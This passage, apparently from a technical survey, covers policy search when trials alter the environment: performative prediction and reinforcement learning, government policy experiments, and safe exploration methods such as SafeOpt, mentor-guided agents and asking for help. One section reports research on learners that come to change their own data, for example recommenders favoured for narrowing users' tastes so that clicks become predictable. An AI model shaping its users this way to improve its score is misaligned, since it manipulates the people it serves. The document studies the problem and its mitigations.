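Suppose the firm knows that $A$ shifts by at most 0.5 per unit of price. It charges 6, observes that $A$ is 9 and earns 18. At a price of 1, $A$ could be at most 11.5, for a profit of 10.5, so the firm can reject that price without trying it. The same calculation rules out every price below 2 and above 6. If the firm knew only that its profit was 18, it could not rule out any price. The most promising remaining price is 4, which could earn up to 24. The firm tries it, earns 24 and can stop, because no other price could earn as much.

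The search ends this quickly because the true response is exactly as strong as the assumed limit. With a looser limit of 1, the first trial would rule out only prices below 1.5. A limit that is too tight is worse, because the firm might discard the best price without trying it.

The full algorithm allows for noise. It spreads trials over the policies still in contention, discards those whose best possible result is too poor, and repeats the process on a finer grid. Regret against the optimal policy grows roughly as

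$$\sqrt T+T^{\frac{d+1}{d+2}}(L\varepsilon)^{\frac{d}{d+2}},$$

where $d$ reflects how many nearly optimal policies the searcher has to tell apart. It is at most the number of adjustable settings. After a million trials, the power of $T$ in the second part is 10,000 for $d=1$ but about 316,000 for $d=10$. If the data hardly respond, the second part vanishes, however irregular the loss is.

If the data shift in proportion to the settings, as $A$ does with price, the searcher can estimate that relationship directly. Regret then grows only as $\sqrt T$, apart from logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the number of settings.

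Both results assume that each policy produces the same data whenever it runs. If customers take months to respond, the searcher must wait or model the delay. If there are only a few prices to compare, the searcher can instead use the Strategic Experts Algorithm, which evaluates each price over increasingly long periods of use.

### Environments that respond slowly

A slow response makes a bad change look good at first. A firm that raises its price from 4 to 5 earns 25 until customers react and 22.5 afterward, so a trial that ends before they react would lead the firm to adopt the higher price.

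Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the new data depend on both the present policy and the previous data. Their $\varepsilon$ limits the effect of each. If it is below 1, the data settle under any fixed policy, and the best policy is the one with the lowest loss after they settle. Refitting every round converges if

$$\varepsilon\left(1+\frac{\beta}{\gamma}\right)<1,$$

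which is stricter than the condition for an immediate response. With $\beta=\gamma$, $\varepsilon$ must be below 1/2 instead of below 1.

In their example, a searcher forecasts a number, and the next outcome is $1+\varepsilon\times$(last outcome)$+\varepsilon\times$(forecast). Each refit sets the forecast to the last outcome, so each change in the forecast is $2\varepsilon$ times the previous change. With $\varepsilon=0.6$, the forecasts grow without limit, even though the outcome would settle if the forecast stayed fixed. Waiting for the outcome to settle before each refit makes the forecasts grow faster per refit.

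In the pricing example, a slow response has the opposite effect. With $s=3$, refitting after $A$ has settled makes the price swing more widely each time. If $A$ moves only halfway to its new level each period and the firm refits every period, the price converges to 2.4. A high price lowers $A$, which leads the firm to cut its price, and the slow response keeps the firm from cutting too far. In the forecasting example, a high forecast raises the outcome, which raises the next forecast.

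Brown and colleagues also compared refitting every round with waiting for the data to settle before refitting. The number of rounds needed to come within a distance $\delta$ of the stable point grows as $\log(1/\delta)$ when refitting every round and as $\log^2(1/\delta)$ when waiting. In a simulation of loan applicants, three groups of 18,357 people each adjusted their applications to the lender's scoring rule, with different delays. Refitting every round always converged in less time. With weak and moderate responses, refitting every third round needed fewer refits, which may matter if each one is expensive.

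The quickest group also benefited most, receiving about 2% more favourable predictions than the slowest group over the first ten rounds under either schedule. Someone searching for a policy would miss this difference if they looked only at the average result.

All of this could be treated as reinforcement learning, but the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that specialised methods can be more efficient, because each round provides a sample of the current data as well as a score.

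### Performative reinforcement learning

Setting a fixed price is a single decision, but many policies make decisions across a series of situations. A routing app, for example, affects both how long each road takes and where drivers go next. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extended the theory to such cases by allowing the policy in force to change both the rewards and the probabilities of moving from one situation to another.

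Their example has one situation and two actions. If the policy chooses action $a$ with probability $\theta$, then $a$ gives a reward of $1/2-\varepsilon\theta$ and $b$ gives $1/2+\varepsilon\theta$. Always choosing $b$ is stable and earns 1/2 per step. Choosing $a$ with probability 1/4 earns $1/2+\varepsilon/8$ per step, because it raises the reward for $b$ the rest of the time. A searcher who refits would drop $a$, since it always looks worse in the data.

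Their method refits with a penalty on policies that concentrate on a few situations and actions. The penalty adds curvature, which makes successive policies change less. Convergence is guaranteed if the weight of the penalty exceeds

$$\frac{12\,S^{3/2}(2\varepsilon_r+5S\varepsilon_p)}{(1-\rho)^4},$$

where $S$ is the number of situations, $\varepsilon_r$ and $\varepsilon_p$ limit how strongly rewards and transitions respond, and $\rho$ is the discount factor, by which each later step counts for less. With ten situations, $\rho=0.9$ and both sensitivities at 0.01, the weight has to be about two million. If rewards are at most 1 per step, they would then have almost no influence on the policy.

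Much smaller penalties can work in practice. In Mandal and colleagues' simulations, one agent steered a token across a grid while others could overrule its moves. With a penalty weight of 1, repeated refitting converged unless the other agents reacted very sharply.

Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, aim for the best policy instead of a stable one. Their method estimates the slope of the full result from pairs of nearby policies, as in the pricing test at 4.7 and 4.9, and moves in the direction with the largest estimated improvement. They report the first proof that a search can reach a nearly optimal policy in a polynomial number of steps.

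The proof requires the environment to respond smoothly and every policy to visit every situation often enough. It also requires the objective's bonus for randomness to outweigh the environment's response. For ten situations, four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, the formula allows transition probabilities to change by less than about 0.0000007 per unit of change in the policy, even if all situations come up equally often. The method may work in environments that respond much more, but the guarantee covers only those that barely respond.

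### Stability without smooth responses

Smooth responses are a strong assumption when rivals can abruptly change their strategy. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, avoids this assumption by using mixtures of policies. In each situation, the learner gradually shifts probability towards the actions that scored well, giving more weight to situations that come up often. In the final mixture, each episode uses a policy drawn at random from the $T$ policies the learner has used.

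Mandal proves that the mixture becomes locally stable, meaning that small changes to it offer no improvement on the data it produces. The largest possible improvement, by this first-order measure, is at most

$$\frac{1}{(1-\rho)^2}\sqrt{\frac{S\ln K}{2T}},$$

where $K$ is the number of actions. With ten situations, four actions and $\rho=0.9$, this falls to a tenth of the highest possible total reward after about 69,000 rounds.

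The proof holds however abruptly the environment responds to the current policy, but it requires that earlier policies have no lasting effect. The version that learns from samples also needs to start runs from situations and actions of its choice, which a searcher can't do without resets.

Global stability, which also rules out improvement from large changes, is sometimes impossible. In a version of Mandal's example, a traveller passes ten checkpoints, each with two doors. The safe door always lets the traveller through, and the other does 80% of the time. The same door is safe at every checkpoint, but it is set after the traveller's policy is chosen, to whichever door makes that policy do worse.

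Tossing a coin at every checkpoint gets the traveller through all ten about 35% of the time. If each door has been the safe one half the time, then judging by that record, always using the first door would have succeeded 55% of the time. But a traveller who did this would succeed only 11% of the time, because the environment would make the second door safe. The coin toss is the best policy, even though it isn't globally stable.

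Mandal shows that a related method comes close to global stability if the transition probabilities stay close to a fixed reference. If they differ from it by at most $\varepsilon_P$, the remaining gap is at most about $\rho\varepsilon_P/(1-\rho)^3$. With $\rho=0.9$ and $\varepsilon_P=0.01$, this bound is 9 and the maximum total reward is 10, so the guarantee is weak.

The proof of a gap proportional to $\varepsilon_P$ covers only searches with at most $K/(24\varepsilon_P^2)$ sampled runs, or about 8,300 for 20 actions and $\varepsilon_P=0.01$, although the paper describes the gap as unavoidable. The checkpoint example rules out a perfect result with any amount of data, but it proves only a smaller gap, of order $\varepsilon_P^2$.

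### Learners that change their own data

A policy can also improve its score by making the world easier to predict. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a forecaster predicts one of two outcomes for each person, and the forecasts influence the outcomes. With one choice of numbers, the stable forecaster predicts a 75% chance of one outcome for people in one group, and 75% of them have that outcome. The forecaster with the lowest squared error predicts 83%, but only 77% then have it. Its forecast is too high, but making the outcome more predictable reduces the error by more than the inaccuracy adds.

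When a forecast influences the event it predicts, it can be perfectly calibrated and still be poor. Suppose announcing a probability makes the event happen with exactly that probability. Every forecast is then perfectly calibrated, but a forecast of 50% has the largest possible expected squared error, while forecasts of 0% and 100% have none. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that forecasts can be poor even when they pass a much stricter test of calibration.

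In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike studied when learners come to change the data they later receive. An incentive for this behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's score. It is revealed if the learner, with enough capacity and training, would acquire the behaviour more often than chance. A learner that considers only its immediate score may never discover that it can change its later data, which would leave the incentive hidden.

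Searching over learners can reveal an incentive to change users. Suppose ten recommendation programs each serve a separate group of users and are optimized only to predict the next click. Every month the operator replaces the worst program with a copy of the best. If a program happens to narrow its users' tastes, their clicks become easier to predict the next month, so the operator is more likely to copy that program. None of the programs has to plan ahead, because the monthly comparison rewards the long-term effect.

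Krueger and colleagues tested this in very simple environments, where a learner would almost certainly adopt the behaviour if the incentive was revealed to it. When they added an outer search over learners, the search favoured those that changed their own later data. They then regularly swapped environments between learners, so that the benefit of a change usually went to another learner. Learners that had failed the tests passed them once swapping was added.

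Success in such simple tests doesn't show how well swapping works elsewhere. If the operator reassigns ten groups of users at random, each program still gets its own group back a tenth of the time. Swapping is impossible if all the programs serve the same users. Swapping also removes the penalty for doing damage. In the running example, policy A lowers the next period's payoff by 2, and a learner that moves to a new environment every period would leave that loss to its successor. Swapping therefore suits a searcher who wants learners to ignore their influence on the environment, but not one who wants them to take the harm from that influence into account.

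### Trials run by governments

The people who run a trial may have their own reasons for wanting a particular result. *Preemptive Policy Experimentation* (Callander and Hummel, 2014) models an office holder who expects to lose power to a successor with different aims. Nobody knows exactly what each policy would achieve, but trying one gives some information about similar ones. The office holder experiments only because the result will influence the successor's choice.

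In Callander and Hummel's analysis, the successor keeps the policy if the trial produces a result close to what the successor wants. If the result falls somewhat short, the successor goes further in the same direction, and if it falls far short, the successor returns to the old policy. If it overshoots by enough, the successor picks a policy between the old one and the one tried. An office holder can therefore choose a trial whose likely result will persuade the successor to stay near a policy they can both accept. Because the trial is chosen for its influence, it may not be the most informative one, even if its result is accurate.

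*Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2025) examines how such incentives affect real trials. According to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute, Wang and Yang collected 19,812 government documents from 1980 to 2020 and identified 633 policy experiments, started by 98 central ministries and commissions. The working-paper version reports that in more than 80% of the experiments, the trial sites were more economically developed than a representative sample would have been.

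Local politicians also worked harder to make a policy succeed during its trial than anyone did when it went national. The central government did not fully correct for either problem when it interpreted the results.

The two errors can add up. Suppose a policy raises incomes by 4% in richer counties and 1% in poorer ones, and half of all counties are in each group. The national effect is 2.5%. If three-quarters of the trial sites are richer counties, the trial's estimate is 3.25%. If extra effort by officials adds another percentage point, the estimate rises to 4.25%.

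Choosing trial sites at random would remove the error from testing in richer counties, but not the error from officials making extra effort during a trial, because officials in poorer counties also have reasons to impress the central government. Comparing trial sites with counties that have no trial doesn't remove the second error either, since the extra effort occurs only where there is a trial. The government could record how much money and staff time went into each trial and check whether the rest of the country could match it. It could also stop rewarding officials for good trial results.

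A trial can also change the politics around the policy it tests. The Technology Policy Institute's *Why Policy Experiments Never End* argues that a policy's supporters often organise before there is enough evidence to judge it. Ending the trial is then politically difficult even if the policy has failed, so the government may no longer be able to return to the previous policy.

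## Searching when some trials cannot be undone

Rittel and Webber (1973) argue in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* that planners often get only one attempt at a public problem. If a new freeway disappoints, the city can't get its money back or undo the changes in people's lives. An experimental school curriculum affects its pupils into adulthood. Rittel and Webber add that attempts to repair the damage create new problems of the same kind.

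If a curriculum fails, the harm is serious and permanent because its pupils can't repeat their childhood, but the school authority can still find the best curriculum for later pupils. In a trap, by contrast, no later choice can make up for the bad trial. Rittel and Webber's claim that planners can't learn by trial and error fits traps much better than it fits the curriculum.

### How many risky trials are worth making

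Suppose each new candidate has a 1% chance of ending everything, which gives a result of 0. If it doesn't, the searcher learns the candidate's exact quality, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. After $n$ trials the searcher uses the best candidate for good. The best of $n$ candidates has an expected quality of $n/(n+1)$, so the expected result is

$$0.99^n\cdot\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

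| Trials | Chance of survival | Expected quality of the best | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 95% | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 9 | 91% | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 90% | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 82% | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 37% | 0.99 | 0.36 |

Another trial would always help if there were no risk, but with the risk, the expected result is highest at 9 or 10 trials, which give exactly the same value. After $n$ trials, another is worth making only if $n+1<1/\sqrt p$, where $p$ is the risk per trial. Reducing $p$ by a factor of 100 therefore justifies only about ten times as many trials.

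A searcher who can stop at any time does a little better by accepting the first candidate whose quality is at least 0.868. The expected result is then also 0.868. The search takes about seven trials on average and has a 7% chance of ending in ruin.

These rules require the searcher to know the risk of disaster in each trial, and a run of trials without a disaster is little evidence of what that risk is. Even a hundred such trials are compatible with a 3% risk per trial, and at that risk the searcher should have stopped after five.

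### Why an agent that explores everything comes to grief

A searcher who keeps making trials with a fixed 1% risk will eventually be ruined. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a more general result. They call an agent asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the value of its policy approaches the best value still available from its present position, even if that position is a trap. The argument runs as follows:

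1. Suppose an agent has opened a certain valve ten times and never opens it again, although it keeps getting the chance.
2. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen, but opening the valve an eleventh time there brings the highest possible reward for ever.
3. An agent that left the valve alone would stay far from optimal in that environment. To be asymptotically optimal everywhere, it has to open the valve again, and the same reasoning applies after the eleventh time and every later one.
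4. The argument covers any computable plan of finite length that the agent keeps having the chance to carry out. If one such plan destroys the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon$, the chance of surviving $N$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. For $\varepsilon=1\%$ and 500 attempts, that is under 1%.

The agent therefore ends up destroyed unless opportunities for destruction stop arising. If they do stop, Cohen and colleagues call the agent incapacitated. An agent that only has to be optimal on average over time may survive while the opportunities continue, but not if they keep arising in a fixed share of all periods.

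The proof assumes that the agent can't rule out any computable environment in advance. It also assumes that the true environment never offers permanent, nearly maximal reward, since an agent that had this would have no reason to explore further. The same result holds for the asymptotically optimal agents that Cohen and colleagues review, even without the second assumption.

The theorem doesn't specify how long destruction takes, so it can't be used to estimate the risk of a search of 20 candidates. "Incapacitated" can also describe a harmless outcome, such as an engineer bolting the dangerous valve shut. Cohen and colleagues concede that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated just because it can't destroy itself.

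The theorem also doesn't show that all learning ends this way, because an agent can decide that it has explored enough. In one of their examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. Another action gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that the date never comes. The agent discounts rewards by a further 10% at each step. At the start, trying the uncertain action is worth about 0.59, so the agent should try it. If a try at step 100 still gives 0, the probability that the date will never come is 102/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, which is less than the safe 1/2, so the agent should stop, even though it may miss a reward of 1 forever and so isn't asymptotically optimal.

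Ryabko and Hutter consider a different fallback, which guarantees only the best long-run average reward still available after the worst possible history. If a cracked boiler earns nothing, the guaranteed average is zero.

### What the searcher has to know beforehand

Safer methods all rely on knowledge that the searcher has before the first trial. They differ in what kind.

| Approach | What the searcher needs at the start |
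|---|---|
| Stay where return is likely | Probabilities for how the environment works, including what familiar places reveal about unfamiliar ones |
| Expand from a known safe set | One safe candidate, and limits on how sharply results can change between similar candidates |
| Assume the worst | A list of possible environments that includes the true one, and a trusted mentor |
| Delegate uncertain choices | A finite list of possible environments, and an adviser who never enters a trap |
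| Ask for help | A mentor whose policy is of a known, learnable kind, and situations similar enough for old answers to apply |

### Staying where return is likely

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, let a robot explore only where it can probably return home. A policy is safe at level $\delta$ if, whenever somebody recalls the robot, a single return policy would bring it home with probability at least $\delta$.

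A robot may fail to return even when a way back exists. Suppose a valley has two exits, one safe and one ending in a pit, and the robot doesn't know which is which. Any return policy then has a 50% chance of failing.

Even deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it quickly for every large problem. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check:

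1. Update the probabilities with the latest observations.
2. Find the return policy with the best guaranteed chance of getting home from each place.
3. Among the exploring policies that meet the required chance of return, choose the one that promises the most new information.
4. Take one step and repeat.

They simulated a rover on a two-kilometre strip of Mars. It could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could easily enter a crater that it couldn't leave. The table shows how much information the rover gained about the terrain in 15,000 steps, apparently from one run at each level.

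| Required chance of return | Information gained |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

The rover without a safety rule soon got stuck in a crater and learned the least. Caution can therefore help exploration, although the loosest of the three safety levels worked best here. A safety level of 100% was impossible on this terrain.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the probabilities behind it. The stricter condition can also overestimate danger, and in one small test its estimate was twice the true risk. A more serious problem is that the published pseudocode treats the robot's current position as home at every step. The 98% guarantee then applies to each new plan rather than to the whole expedition, so risks can add up.

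### Expanding from a known safe set

If similar settings give similar results, the searcher can move outward from a setting known to be safe. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) presents SafeOpt, a version of Bayesian optimisation based on this idea. It was developed for uses such as electrical stimulation of injured spinal cords, where a bad setting may hurt the patient.

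Let $h$ be the lowest acceptable score and $L$ the most the score can change per unit of distance between settings. If $\ell(x)$ is a reliable lower limit on the score of a safe setting $x$, then another setting $x'$ is also safe when

$$\ell(x)-L\,d(x,x')\ge h,$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two. Suppose a pump at speed 50 scores at least 8, the lowest acceptable score is 5, and the score changes by at most 0.5 per unit of speed. Every speed from 44 to 56 is then safe. If a test shows that speed 56 scores at least 7, the safe range extends to 60.

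Each round of SafeOpt has four steps:

1. Work out the safe set from the current limits.
2. Find the safe settings that might, if they score well, add new settings to the set.
3. Find the safe settings that might be the best.
4. Test whichever of these settings has the most uncertain score.

With high probability, the search never tests a setting whose true score is below $h$, and it eventually comes close to the best setting it can reach safely. That may not be the best setting overall. If speeds between 62 and 70 are unsafe and the best speed is 80, the search stays below 62.

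SafeOpt also assumes that one trial does not affect the next. In the running example, if the lowest acceptable score is 7.5, either policy is safe in steady use, but B scores only 7 immediately after A. When trials change the environment, the searcher has to check sequences of actions. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) does this for a simulated rover by combining SafeOpt's growing safe set with a requirement that the rover can return from wherever it goes. The method only covers environments where each action has a fixed result.

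Even without carry-over, the guarantee often fails in practice. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, point out that most implementations replace the proven margin of error with a rule of thumb, usually two standard deviations, so the proof no longer applies. The proven margin depends on an upper limit on the unknown function's "norm", a measure of how complicated the function is. Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive this limit from ordinary engineering knowledge. Guessing it does not solve the problem, because *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) found that setting it too low led to unsafe trials, while setting it too high can leave the search stuck where it started.

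One response is to compute a deliberately high estimate of the norm from the search's own data. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) proves a safety guarantee for a method of this kind. Fiedler and colleagues instead drop the norm from the safety check and use only $L$ and a limit on the measurement error. If the error is at most 1, a measured score of 8 at speed 50 shows that speeds from 46 to 54 are safe.

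That is easier to justify, but somebody still has to know $L$, the limit on how sharply results can change. Such a limit is also hard to defend for many traps. For example, a boiler that works well at one pressure may crack at a slightly higher one. The searcher should therefore apply the limit to a quantity that changes gradually as danger approaches, such as the strain in the boiler wall, rather than to whether the boiler has cracked.

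### Assuming the worst, with a mentor

A mentor is a person or existing policy that the searcher trusts to act safely, but not necessarily well. Cohen and colleagues respond to their own theorem with an agent called Mentee, which never explores by itself. Mentee hands control to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero.

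They prefer a mentor who acts to a supervisor who only vetoes, at least in complicated environments. An experienced pilot may never enter some dangerous sequence of manoeuvres because it is complicated and unfamiliar, yet might not recognise the danger in time to stop somebody else.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, add worst-case reasoning. The agent starts with a list of possible environments and a probability for each. At every step, it does the following:

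1. Take the most probable environments until their total probability exceeds a set level $\beta$.
2. Judge each policy by the lowest value it would have in any of these environments, and pick the policy for which this is highest.
3. Draw one environment and one guess about the mentor's policy at random, according to their current probabilities. If the mentor would do better there by more than a random margin, or if every policy's worst case is zero, let the mentor act. Otherwise, follow the chosen policy.

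Suppose there are three possible environments, with probabilities of 60%, 36% and 4%. A familiar action gives a reward of 0.6 in all three. A new action gives 0.9 in the first, 0.8 in the second and 0 in the third. With $\beta=95\%$, the agent considers only the first two environments and prefers the new action. With $\beta=97\%$, it considers all three and rejects the new action, although that action's average reward is 0.83.

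As with Mentee, the agent's long-run performance at least matches the mentor's, and requests for help become rare. The more unusual guarantee concerns events that have never happened before. The probability that the agent never causes a given event for the first time is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c\,w}.$$

Here $w$ is the initial probability of the true environment, and $c$ measures how $w$ compares with the initial probability of a second environment, which is identical until the event happens and gives no reward afterwards. Until the event, both environments fit the data equally well, so experience never makes the second less probable relative to the first. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent keeps considering the second environment, and the worst-case value of causing the event is zero.

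Nobody has to describe the disaster in advance, as long as a computer could detect it within the limits set for the agent's models. But $\beta$ may have to be extreme. If $w$ and $c$ are both 1%, a 99% guarantee requires $\beta$ to be 99.9999%. The agent will then avoid welcome new events as well as disasters. The calculations are also intractable for any rich list of environments, and the performance results hold only in the limit, with no convergence rate given. The guarantee doesn't apply if the mentor causes the disaster.

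### Delegating uncertain choices

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives rates for both the loss and the amount of help the searcher gets from an adviser. The rates assume that the environment has finitely many situations and actions, and that the searcher has a finite list of hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis describes both the environment and the adviser. The adviser must never take an action that leads into a trap, and in every situation must have at least a small chance $\varepsilon$ of taking the best action.

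1. Divide the search into intervals. At the start of each, draw a hypothesis according to its current probability and adopt the best policy for it.
2. Before each action, check whether the adviser might take it under every remaining hypothesis. If so, it is safe, and the searcher takes it.
3. If not, let the adviser choose the action.
4. Update the probabilities after each round and drop any hypothesis that has become very unlikely.

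When one of two actions is fatal, the searcher may need to delegate only one round to the adviser. The adviser's choice rules out the hypothesis that the chosen action is fatal, so the searcher can repeat that action from then on.

A searcher that discounts future rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per round in effect plans about $1/(1-\gamma)$ rounds ahead. Regret grows as $(1-\gamma)^{-3/4}$, and the number of delegated rounds grows as $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. For a horizon of a million rounds, these rates give a regret of about 32,000 and about 32 delegated rounds, ignoring other factors.

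With ten hypotheses, four actions and $\varepsilon=0.1$, those factors raise the 32 delegated rounds to about 13,500, still under 1.4% of the horizon. The limit on regret becomes useful only when the horizon reaches at least 32 million rounds. Both figures leave out a constant that Kosoy doesn't specify. The searcher must also fix the horizon in advance. The main weakness is that a searcher who treats the adviser's actions as proof of safety will repeat any fatal mistake the adviser makes.

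Delegating every choice to the adviser would be safe but could be very wasteful, because if no action is dangerous, even someone who acts at random meets Kosoy's conditions for an adviser.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

A finite list of hypotheses is unrealistic when no situation recurs exactly. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace it with an assumption about similarity between situations. In their model, the payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The searcher wants to maximise the product of these chances, which is the chance of surviving the whole search.

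Ordinary learning guarantees are far too weak when some trials cannot be undone. If each round carries an extra 1% risk of catastrophe, the regret over $T = 10{,}000$ rounds is 100. Bandit theorists would consider this good because it is only $\sqrt T$, but surviving every round is practically impossible. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret, not just the average per round, to shrink to zero as the search gets longer.

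The searcher never sees the payoffs and learns only from the mentor's actions. If the mentor's action in one situation is safe, it must also be nearly safe in similar situations. Reusing the mentor's action from a situation at distance $d$ adds at most $Ld$ to the risk, where $L$ is a constant. With $L=0.5$ and $d=0.01$, the extra risk is at most 0.5%. Taking that risk a thousand times could still reduce the chance of survival to 0.7%, so a longer search requires closer matches.

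The searcher needs more than similarity. Plaut and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, a searcher who asks in a shrinking share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The searcher also has to know what kind of policy the mentor follows, and that kind must be simple enough to learn if mistakes were harmless. An example is "close the bridge when the wind exceeds a certain speed", where only the speed is unknown. Even this rule is too hard to learn if an opponent can choose each wind speed exactly, but it becomes learnable if the speeds vary randomly enough. Under these conditions, both the total regret and the share of rounds in which the searcher asks shrink to zero.

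This regret compares the searcher with the mentor in the situations that arose, so, like ordinary regret, it leaves out the harm from steering into worse situations than the mentor would have met. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to environments where actions have irreversible effects. In these environments, regret and the number of questions both grow more slowly than the length of the search.

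All of these methods also assume that the mentor can answer before the searcher has to act. An aircraft can't stop and wait for an answer the way a Mars rover can. Moldovan and Abbeel give the delay between Earth and the rover as 16.6 minutes, during which the rover could drive about 20 metres.

### Testing on a model or a small copy

A searcher can avoid many dangerous trials by testing candidates in a simulation or on an expendable copy of the environment. But a simulation may leave out whatever makes the real environment dangerous, which Kosoy gives as a reason not to rely on simulation for spacecraft or surgery. Plaut and colleagues add that a system trained in a laboratory will eventually meet situations the laboratory didn't include.

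The risk of searching in a simulation depends on whether high-scoring candidates are more likely to have flaws that the simulation misses. Suppose a simulation measures quality correctly, but one in 1,000 candidates has a fatal flaw that it doesn't show. The searcher tests $n$ candidates in the simulation and uses only the winner in reality. If the flaw is unrelated to the score, the chance of ruin is 0.1% whatever $n$ is.

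A simulation that leaves out wear will favour policies that run the machine hard, which are the ones most likely to break it. In the worst case, flawed candidates always score highest, so the searcher picks one whenever the list contains any. The expected result is then $0.999^n\cdot n/(n+1)$, which is the earlier formula with a smaller risk.

| Candidates simulated | Result if flaws are unrelated to scores | Result if flawed candidates score highest |
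|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 31 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.37 |

In the last column, every simulated trial adds as much risk as a real one would, although nothing goes wrong until the end. A searcher who can run a million simulations should therefore trust the winning policy less than one who can run ten.

A safer use of a model is to supply knowledge that a safe search needs anyway. Fiedler and colleagues suggest detailed simulations as one source for the limit on how sharply results can change. Moldovan and Abbeel gave their rover a height map made from orbit, but treated each height as uncertain and let the rover correct the map as it drove. An error in the map could still mislead the rover, but the rover had a chance to detect it before making a move it could not undo.

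Trials on small real copies include effects that nobody thought to simulate, and they limit the damage from a bad trial. Suppose a country has 100 similar towns, and each tries a different candidate with the same 1% risk of ruin as before. On average, one town is ruined. If the other towns then adopt the best surviving candidate, its expected quality is about 0.99. The country's overall result is about 0.98, compared with 0.82 for one searcher who runs every trial on the whole country. This assumes that ruin doesn't spread between towns, and that a policy that is safe and good in one town is safe and good in the rest.

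Rittel and Webber doubt the second assumption. A city planning a subway may closely resemble San Francisco, but differences in where people live and how they commute can outweigh the similarities. They argue that there could always be another difference of overriding importance. That is true, but the searcher can look for signs of one by testing the same few candidates in several towns. If the candidates rank differently from town to town, one town's result is a poor guide to the next.

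A trial in one town may not predict the effects of a nationwide policy, even if all the towns are identical, because some effects depend on how many towns adopt it. A town that raises taxi drivers' pay may attract drivers from its neighbours, but if every town raises pay, there are no lower-paying neighbours to attract them from. The searcher can detect such effects by testing the policy across a whole region before going nationwide, and by keeping the old policy in some places until slow effects have had time to appear.
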